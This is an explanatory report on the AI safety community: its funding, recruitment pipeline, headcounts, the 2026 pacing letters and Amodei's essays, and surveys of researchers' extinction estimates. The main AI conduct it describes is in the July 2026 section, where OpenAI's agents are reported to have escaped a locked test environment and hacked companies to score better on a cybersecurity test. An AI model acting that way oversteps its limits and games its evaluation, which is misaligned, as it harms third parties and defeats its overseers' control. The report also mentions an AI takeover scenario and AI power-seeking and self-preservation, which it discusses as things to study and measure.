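| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $55 million over five years | A technology policy centre at Georgetown University |
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | About $132 million by the end of June | AI, pandemics and other causes |
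| 2022 | FTX and its associates | $500 million | Shares in the AI company Anthropic |

The OpenAI grant gave Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, a seat on OpenAI's board. When Open Philanthropy announced the grant, it disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei, an OpenAI researcher, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The two Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and critics still bring up these ties.

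The Future Fund opened in February 2022, and its staff talked about giving away up to $1 billion that year. In November customers rushed to withdraw their deposits from FTX, which didn't have the money. The whole team resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund probably could not honour many of its promised grants, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The bankruptcy estate sold the Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying FTX's creditors.

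The field was left depending heavily on Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. The EA Crux Project's wiki page *Field Building Analysis* estimates that all philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2024 came to $110 million to $130 million, about a quarter of what FTX had put into one AI company.

### From a reading group to a job

In a 2024 study, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, several of them from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, asked how this community forms and keeps going. They treated AI safety as an epistemic culture, meaning a set of shared practices by which a group decides what it knows. They traced the origins of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety, then examined four practices: forecasting, research papers, prize competitions, and online community-building through forums and career advice.

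They studied one community qualitatively and deliberately left out the AI ethics community, so they can't show whether AI safety researchers recruit and persuade one another more than economists do. The study also appeared in a journal issue whose editors, as Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* reports, believed that a small group of industrialists limited what computer scientists could say in their own publications.

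Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imagined undergraduate who joins a student group and ends up building language models at a technology company. With figures from other sources added, her route might look like this:

1. She joins a group at her university and reads *Superintelligence* with it. In a 2023 survey by Open Philanthropy, 25 percent of respondents named university groups among the four main influences on their careers, according to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*.
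2. On the forums she finds 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and has put AI safety first since 2016. In the same survey, 20 percent of respondents named it.
3. She reads forecasts of when machines will match people at most kinds of work. If the forecasters expect this in ten years, a six-year doctorate looks like a poor plan, so she looks for a faster way in.
4. She applies to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers for a few months. She writes a paper there and posts it on a forum, where senior people may comment within days. No journal has to accept it first.
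5. She enters a prize competition. In 2022 the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could substantially change its staff's minds about the future of AI.
6. A company hires her. Longterm Wiki's *80,000 Hours* gives 78 percent as the share of MATS alumni who work on alignment, and reports that more than 40 percent of the people in Anthropic's own fellowship get permanent jobs there.

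Even if nobody on this route deceives her, the people who tell her that the problem is urgent also judge her work and know who is hiring. The same foundation may have paid for the student group, the career advice and the training.

In the 2023 survey, 60 percent of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the surveying team was funding. This suggests that the funder's money influenced people, but it doesn't show what proportion of students the programmes persuade, because a student who read *Superintelligence*, was unconvinced and went into banking was unlikely to get the questionnaire.

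### Counting the profession

Stephen McAleese made the most widely used count of people working on AI safety. His 2022 forum post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, listed organisations, estimated how many people at each worked on safety, and added them up. The totals were about 300 full-time equivalents in technical research and 100 in other work, such as policy. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put the figures at about 600 and 500.

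Comparing the two totals suggests that the field grew by 40 percent a year, but the counts don't seem to cover the same things. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* draws on the 2025 analysis and gives annual growth of 21 percent for technical staff and 30 percent for the rest. Working back from 2025 at those rates gives about 340 technical staff in 2022, which is close to McAleese's original estimate, and about 230 non-technical staff, which is more than twice the 100 he counted at the time.

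Perhaps a third of the apparent rise in non-technical staff comes from counting people the first estimate missed. Counted the same way throughout, the whole field grew by about 25 percent a year and roughly doubled in three years.

Such numbers are uncertain, as readers' corrections to McAleese's first list show. He cut his figure for the research group Epoch from 10 to 4. One reader had heard that Georgetown's policy centre employed well under ten safety researchers. Another pointed out that he had counted the same person at two Cambridge centres. In 2025 he again agreed to add organisations he had not come across.

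The definition affects the count more than these mistakes do. According to EA Crux Project, the 2025 count covers organisations that explicitly call their work AI safety. 80,000 Hours estimates that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, including academics and staff at the big laboratories. The student who took a job at a technology company might appear in one figure but not the other.

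### Companies founded by people who feared AI

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that AI was the risk that worried him most this century. In February 2015 Sam Altman, an investor in start-ups, wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That December he, Musk and others announced OpenAI, partly because they did not want Google, which had bought DeepMind, to control the technology alone. Dario Amodei co-wrote a paper about AI's risks in 2016, joined OpenAI, and left with several colleagues to start Anthropic in 2021.

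Critics argue that fear of superhuman AI brought it closer. Futurists spent years persuading clever and rich people that such AI was possible and would matter more than anything else. Some of those people feared it and founded companies to build it before somebody careless did, and each new company gave the others a reason to hurry.

DeepMind's founders approached Thiel, an early investor, through the Singularity Summit. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in general AI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may not have been impartial, since Yudkowsky wanted OpenAI shut down, but he was in a position to know.

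However, fear of AI can't fully explain the development of large language models. Google researchers who were trying to improve machine translation published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. Chips were also getting faster for reasons unrelated to that fear. Someone would probably have built very large language models without OpenAI, though perhaps some years later.

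Amodei sets out the founders' answer in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that many groups can build powerful AI, so the danger depends on how they build it. A careful company can publish its safety methods, show that caution is compatible with making money, and push its rivals to copy it. He calls this a "Race to the Top". For example, when someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

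This seems like a real way to influence a rival that is short of researchers. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes it too, but worries that candidates may name whatever practice they think Anthropic would like to hear about. His larger objection is that Anthropic encourages its rivals to copy its speed along with its caution.

Amodei partly concedes the point, writing that a leading company can do more to raise others' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". The dispute therefore depends on how much sooner dangerous machines will arrive because Anthropic exists, and how much more careful everyone will be when they do. Nobody has measured either. The company was worth founding if it brings the machines forward by six months and its methods prevent a disaster, but not if rivals copy only its speed.

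Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. Anthropic's founders can argue that this is why a careful company has to be near the front, where others notice it. But it also suggests that one company can't slow the others by waiting.

### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

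ChatGPT also changed the opinions of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose careers owed nothing to the futurists. They had done as much as anyone to make deep learning work, and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun.

Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75, so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect the company. He told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but that he no longer thought so.

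For decades he had assumed that computer models would improve as they became more like brains. His main reason was that he now suspected they already learned in a better way than brains do. A large language model had at most about a trillion connections, against roughly 100 trillion in a human brain, yet it stored far more facts than any person.

Digital machines can also share what they learn. Suppose two copies of a network read different halves of a library. Each adjusts the strengths of its connections as it reads, and if the copies combine their adjustments, both benefit from the whole library. Two people who had each read half would have to explain it to each other in sentences, which takes years and loses most of it. Hinton thought thousands of copies learning this way could know much more than people do.

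This is an argument only that machines may become cleverer than people, which is half of what he feared. For the other half, he relied on instrumental convergence, the idea that more control helps with nearly any goal.

Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it might take a few years or a couple of decades. He had known the arguments about losing control of AI for some time. He later wrote that he had not taken them seriously enough, explaining that researchers naturally want to feel good about their work. Thinking about the future of his children and grandchild helped change his mind.

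LeCun saw the same systems and was not persuaded. He thought language models lacked too much of what people and animals know about the physical world to become dangerous in the way his friends feared. The three men knew the technology about equally well, so ignorance of the field can't explain either side's view.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories included Bengio, Musk and Russell, but the laboratories carried on. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

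Hinton and Bengio signed the 2023 statement, and so did Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. The 2015 letter had left extinction out so that more people could sign it. The 2023 statement mentioned no AI risk except extinction and did not say what anyone should do, so people could sign it in good faith and continue training larger models.

Amodei later explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) why he had thought a pause made little sense at the time. He asked what anyone would have done with the extra months, since the models of 2023 could hardly act or deceive. Studying those models to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. This is a fair objection to a six-month pause in research, but it is less persuasive about governments, which could have used the time to write laws.

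### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies to score better on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He said people might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

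A week later, employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported over 1,200 the next day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 in early August.

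The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted by SmarterX. They included Amodei, Legg, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who by then ran a rival company.

The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, but did not say that anyone should slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the letter in similar terms, saying that the world will need to pace AI "at some point in the future". The blogger thezvi reprints OpenAI's statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The number of signatures is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people saw the letter and declined to sign. But nobody could dismiss the signatories as unfamiliar with today's technology, as Andrew Ng had dismissed Hawking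 and Musk.

Earlier that year, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI had signed a similar letter after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing to allow its technology to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The letter urged their own employers to refuse the same uses, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

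### A resignation and an essay

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely thought it might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes him comparing the two companies. He thought people at OpenAI might not have fully absorbed the danger, while those at Anthropic understood it but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology first.

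Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. But he feared what would happen as the pressure to race grew, because people under that pressure "have to cut corners".

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* a few days later. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next AI. This is recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion. In 2009 most of the AAAI panel had seen no project that could lead to one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that by late 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its systems.

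His other reason was OpenAI's escaped agents. The damage had been small, but he thought that an equally misaligned group of more capable agents might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He proposed three steps:

1. Companies let outside evaluators work inside them, with access like an employee's, to check whether they keep their safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
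2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, so far as anyone can verify it.

Altman promised to admit evaluators too, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". The American and Chinese governments, the two that mattered most, were less receptive. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times described the idea as an attempt to keep China out of global AI governance. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further than Amodei, proposing a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Later in September, the White House and leading companies signed a voluntary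 accord that, by Amodei's account, encouraged measures like his first step, and the United States and China agreed on a hotline for AI incidents.

### October to December 2026

In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, assess its models and safety practices. METR found in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic went public in November at $83 a share.

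On 30 November Amodei published his second essay, proposing five principles for a law. Companies would have to assess a new model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model and could block it. Every frontier company would have to admit outside evaluators. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Regulators could stop further training or release if models crossed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he gave no values for those thresholds.

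Anthropic had already delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and had paused the general release of new frontier models. It had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work. The company also adopted its own waiting period, but it was only 14 days long.

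In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) could hardly find words for how small he thought the slowdown Amodei was offering was. After the first essay, he had compared Amodei to someone who drives at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and proposes slowing to 50. Now he thought 85 was more accurate. If six more generations of models separated us from something dangerous, a 14-day wait for each would add twelve weeks in all.

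Amodei had called the wait a first small step and an experiment, and thought six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both men may be right, because six weeks is very little time to understand a new kind of mind, even though it is a lot to give a competitor.

Other critics doubted the method. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that regulators can't judge models one at a time because nobody knows how to determine reliably what a model might do, so companies could continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". The promise about evaluators was also proving hard to keep. By early December, thezvi wrote, the companies were letting evaluators in but, to protect trade secrets, not giving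 them everything an employee could see.

### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Many people suspect that AI companies warn about their products in order to sell them, because saying that a machine might end the world implies that it is powerful, which appeals to investors. Quartz observed that an essay Amodei wrote in January 2026 also worked as a positioning statement, and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that the September essay came out while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

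The best reply to the charge that these warnings are marketing is that some people gave up or risked a good deal of money to make them. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned his shares. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* contrasts him with earlier critics, most of whom had cashed out first. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, was another exception. He risked shares worth about $1.7 million by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company, though OpenAI later let him keep them. Coxon also said that executives sounded calmer in the press than in private, and one would expect the reverse if the warnings were marketing. Outsiders can't check those private conversations, and he still held OpenAI stock, but it's hard to see how his warning would have raised its price.

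These cases answer the charge better for Coxon and Hinton than for Amodei, who became extremely rich while giving his warnings. But he was working on AI's risks in 2016, five years before he had a company to advertise, and the dispute with the Pentagon was expensive, which makes publicity an unlikely motive for it.

Some critics also suspect that the companies want rules that protect them from competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argued that only the big laboratories can afford "armies of lawyers", so they would write the rules and then shut out newcomers. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a partisan column, adds that Anthropic's founders, investors, relatives and friends control the organisations that would do the checking.

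The column exaggerates, since knowing someone, or even taking a grant from him, does not mean obeying him. But a government that hired evaluators from this small network would need rules about conflicts of interest, as it does for auditors. Le Pogam's complaint fits Amodei's proposal less well. The law would apply only to frontier companies, so a small start-up would be exempt until it was large enough to afford the lawyers. Amodei also wanted states to be free to pass stricter laws and courts to keep holding companies liable for harm, whereas a company seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite.

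Anthropic's lobbyists had supported nearly the opposite of what the essay proposed. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with many of the essay's proposals but pointed out that the lobbyists had backed only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. The bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophe was imminent. Bullock did not think the mismatch between the essay and the lobbying was accidental.

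This is the strongest evidence for the charge, because it compares what the company wrote with what it did. Bullock also proposed settling the matter by having somebody draft the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it. Nobody had tried this by early December.

If the companies' motives were cynical, their warnings would be poor evidence of danger, but Hinton's and Bengio's concerns would still need an answer. Le Pogam also sells AI, so his objections call for the same caution.

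### Whether the community is too closed

Transformer quotes the researcher Naomi Saphra on AI safety people who want to "recruit you to their religion". Some insiders share the worry in a milder form. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews from 2023 and early 2024 in which researchers, asked about the community's mistakes, named insularity, too little independent thinking, and support for the leading AI companies. The forum post *Now What* makes fun of a "pyramid scheme" argument, in which a newcomer hopes to double his impact by recruiting two people like himself. If everyone did that, nobody would do the research.

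People from outside AI safety can find the field hard to enter. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in law, technology, policy and similar work described joining it as the most complicated career change they had ever made. A 45-year-old lawyer may know more about regulating companies than her new colleagues, but she still has to learn whom to ask and which terms to use, which a student who has spent three years on the forums already knows.

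Defenders can reply that the community built its own institutions because the existing ones weren't interested. A doctoral student who wanted to study the control of superhuman machines in 2010 would have had great trouble finding a supervisor. The community also pays people to disagree with it, as the Future Fund tried to do with its prize. Strangers on its forums corrected McAleese's figures. The community has also grown, and Transformer reports that applications to MATS have increased about twentyfold.

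That explains why the community began apart from academia, but it is a weaker reason for staying apart now that professors want to work on the subject. More applicants don't necessarily bring more variety if the same people choose among them by the same standards. In the Future Fund's competition, the fund itself picked the judges whom entrants had to persuade. Hinton and Bengio are a better answer, since they were well known before this pipeline existed and reached their conclusions largely from their own work on neural networks.

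The dependence on one funder is harder to defend. According to Longterm Wiki, 80,000 Hours gets 80 percent of its money from Coefficient Giving. If a few grant-makers are wrong about which dangers matter, their mistake could affect the advice students receive, the training they can get and the jobs they find. For a few months Bankman-Fried's fund was a second large source of money, but effective altruists ran it too.

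## Which AI researchers are concerned, according to surveys

Hinton, Bengio and the employees who signed the July 2026 letter stated their views publicly. Most AI researchers never have, so surveys are needed to find out what they think. Since 2012, several groups have written to hundreds or thousands of researchers to ask how likely they think it is that AI will end in catastrophe, but most of those researchers did not answer.

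### From 170 experts to thousands of authors

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an early survey in 2012 and 2013. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 answered. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100 percent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average, respondents gave the worst outcome 18 percent.

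This average mixes groups with very different views. The 72 of the 170 respondents who had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence gave the worst outcome an average probability of 24 percent. Müller and Bostrom also wrote to the hundred most-cited authors in AI, and the 29 who replied gave it 8 percent.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, sends its surveys to a more neutral group, people who have recently published on any topic at leading AI conferences. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents in each of the project's four surveys.

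| Date of survey | Respondents | Response rate | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 (Müller and Bostrom) | 170 | 31% | Will the long-run effect be an existential catastrophe? | Mean 18% |
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | Will the long-run effect be extremely bad, such as human extinction? | Median 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | Will AI cause extinction or similar disempowerment? | Median 5%, mean 15.7% |
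| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | The same | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted. The mean is much higher because a minority of respondents gave very large numbers.

The 2016 respondents were on balance hopeful. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median respondent gave a 20 percent chance to an extremely good outcome and 5 percent to an extremely bad one. Half the respondents thought the argument for Good's intelligence explosion was probably wrong, and 29 percent thought it was probably right. There is no vote from the 2009 panel to compare this with, so nobody can say whether opinion had changed since then, but by 2016 the sceptics were not an overwhelming majority.

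Other surveys have found less concern. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* notes that Baobao Zhang and colleagues got a median of 2 percent on a similar question. Zhang's group also asked whether AI safety should have a higher priority, and *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68 percent of machine learning researchers said yes, compared with 47 percent in the 2016 survey. The figure was 70 percent in 2023 and 72 percent in 2024, so most of the change came before ChatGPT, although the surveys defined AI safety in different ways. Zhang's definition included making systems more robust and trustworthy, goals that someone with no fear of extinction could easily support.

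### How the wording changes the answer

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe the 2023 survey in most detail. They reached 18,459 working email addresses and offered each person $50 to take part. Nearly all the participants estimated the long-run effect of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Each participant also got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random:

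- How likely are future AI advances to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species"? The median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent.
- How likely is human inability to control future AI systems to cause the same outcome? The median was 10 percent and the mean 19.4 percent.
- How likely are AI advances to cause it within the next 100 years? The median was 5 percent and the mean 14.4 percent.

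The second answer should be no higher than the first, because losing control of an AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. People might also use an obedient AI to design a virus. The groups were random and large, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Mentioning a particular route to disaster probably made the disaster easier to imagine. This suggests that many respondents had no settled probability in mind and made one up when they read the question.

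Grace and her colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are not skilled forecasters. They cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were far lower when the question included examples of other unlikely events and their odds. AI researchers, who use numbers every day, may be less affected by the wording, but nobody has shown that they are immune to it.

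Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* states the main criticism in its headline. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that everyone who finished the survey considered outcomes like extinction under two different wordings, and that all four wordings used in the survey gave medians of 5 or 10 percent. This is a good reply to the suspicion that one odd question produced the result, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because thousands of people can make the same mistake.

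Many respondents were both optimistic and worried. About 68 percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

Many respondents doubted that AI systems would seek power, an important step in the argument that AI could cause human extinction. Grace and her colleagues listed eleven traits and asked how likely it was that some advanced AI systems would have each of them in 2043. Over 80 percent of respondents thought some systems would probably find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. They rated "take actions to attain power" the least likely trait, and the only one with a median below an even chance.

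The survey also summarised Russell's argument that an advanced AI does what people ask for, not what they want. More than half of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. Yann LeCun took a similar position in 2015.

### Who gave higher estimates in 2023

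Participants who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates of it. Thinking about the risk may make people more worried, or those who were already worried may spend more time thinking about it.

Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did. But earlier dates did not always come with greater concern. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which respondents as a group gave such machines an even chance of existing moved from 2060 to 2047. Over the same period, the median estimated probability of extinction did not change, and the mean for an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14 to 9 percent.

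The 2023 survey drew on six conferences and journals, while the earlier surveys drew on two conferences. Respondents from those two conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample, so the wider list probably did not affect the comparison much.

### The survey published in September 2026

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results 21 months later. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial outlet Portfolio, carefully describes the results. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. It kept 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

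The median estimate for extinction or similar disempowerment was 10 percent, double the 2023 figure, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. A fairly small shift in opinion could have doubled the median, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. If slightly fewer than half of them say 10 percent or more, the median is likely to be 5, and if slightly more than half do, it is 10. In 2023, between 41 and 51 percent of respondents answered 10 percent or more to the extinction questions, depending on the wording. In 2024, 51 percent did so across the three wordings combined.

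Although the median was higher, support for slowing down was about the same as in 2023. When AI Impacts asked respondents which speed of progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose slower progress and another 34 percent chose faster. The share of all respondents who chose "much slower" did rise, however, from 5 to 9 percent.

Eighty-three percent of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 percent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also reports a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. These results are compatible, since a researcher can think AI poses a serious existential risk and still worry more about something else.

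People who quote the 10 percent figure often simplify it. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described it as "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all", as TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports. The question also covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose control over their affairs, so respondents may have thought the chance of everyone dying was lower than 10 percent.

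*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the others said. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, its 272 participants also gave a figure of 10 percent, but for the chance of catastrophic harm within five years if nobody introduces more safeguards. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage, so someone could agree with this estimate and still think extinction nearly impossible.

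The December 2024 respondents answered before OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and before Amodei called for a slower pace. The only poll since those events is a small one by the website Cybernews, which questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, gives the results. Thirty percent found it very plausible that AI that improves itself would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 percent somewhat plausible. Nearly half still expected AI's long-term effect to be good. Almost 40 percent wanted to slow down the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026) probably describes the same poll in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, and says more than half favoured slowing or stopping.

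Even if Cybernews had drawn its 103 researchers at random, each of these percentages could easily be off by nine or ten points. The poll also used different questions, so it is weak evidence of a change since 2024.

### Who answers the invitation

Nine out of ten people invited to take the fourth survey did not reply. This matters if their opinions differ from those of the people who did, and a reader using the name lilly argued that they probably do. In a comment on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, lilly wrote that researchers who aren't concerned about the risks may not have opened the survey.

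Suppose a survey invites 1,000 researchers, 250 of whom are concerned about AI risk. If 20 percent of the concerned researchers and 10 percent of the others reply, the survey gets 50 responses from the first group and 75 from the second. Concerned researchers then make up 40 percent of respondents, although they are only 25 percent of those invited.

In general, if the true share of concerned people is *p* and they answer *r* times as often as others, their share among the respondents is

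*rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*).

With *r* = 2 and *p* = 25 percent, this is 0.5 / 1.25, or 40 percent. The total response rate in the example is 12.5 percent, so a survey much like the real ones could overstate concern by more than half.

The same formula, rearranged, also gives the true share from a survey result. If a survey finds a share *s*, and people in that group were *r* times as likely to reply as others, the true share is *s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)). In the 2024 survey, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to extinction or disempowerment. The true share would be about 34 percent if such people were twice as likely to reply as others, about 17 percent if they were five times as likely, and about 68 percent if they were half as likely.

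About 760 respondents, nearly 4 percent of the publishing AI researchers invited, gave an estimate of 10 percent or more. That share is a minimum, since it assumes that everyone who didn't respond thought the danger negligible.

Nobody knows the value of *r*, but the 2023 organisers took sensible steps to keep it near 1. They described the subject vaguely in the invitation, so a sceptic had less reason to delete it. They also offered money, which attracts people who don't care about the topic, and a trial had shown that many more people replied when they were paid. The peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but the organisers could only compare groups by things they could look up about people who had not replied, which did not include how worried those people were.

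The most likely error in the fourth survey is instead that it under-represents people at the leading AI companies, who are closest to the newest systems. AI Impacts thinks this happens because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey gets researchers' addresses.

### What researchers know about AI safety

Severin Field, a fellow of an AI safety programme in Cambridge, ran a survey to find out why experts disagree so much about existential risk from AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that he sent it to 1,090 people, of whom 111 answered. Most of the people he wrote to had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He added about 100 doctoral students, some professional contacts and the safety researchers on his own programme. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and a sixth worked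 in industry.

Field asked how well they knew eight concepts, four from machine learning and four from AI safety. The safety concepts were:

- the alignment problem, or how to make AI pursue what people value
- scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors
- instrumental convergence, or the shared pull towards resources and self-preservation
- coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed

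A third of the respondents had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name. The figure was 58 percent for scalable oversight, 63 percent for instrumental convergence and 77 percent for coherent extrapolated volition. Twenty-one percent knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, but in his abstract Field wrongly gives this as the share who had heard of it at all.

Some researchers know the ideas without knowing these terms. Fifty-one percent, evidently including some who didn't know the term "instrumental convergence", agreed with part of what it predicts, that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. The futurists' jargon may still be making the field look stranger to outsiders than its arguments are.

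Field found that respondents' opinions tended to fall into two groups. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool. They thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control. They expected it to try to preserve itself and thought researchers should be concerned. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

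| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce general AI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
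| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

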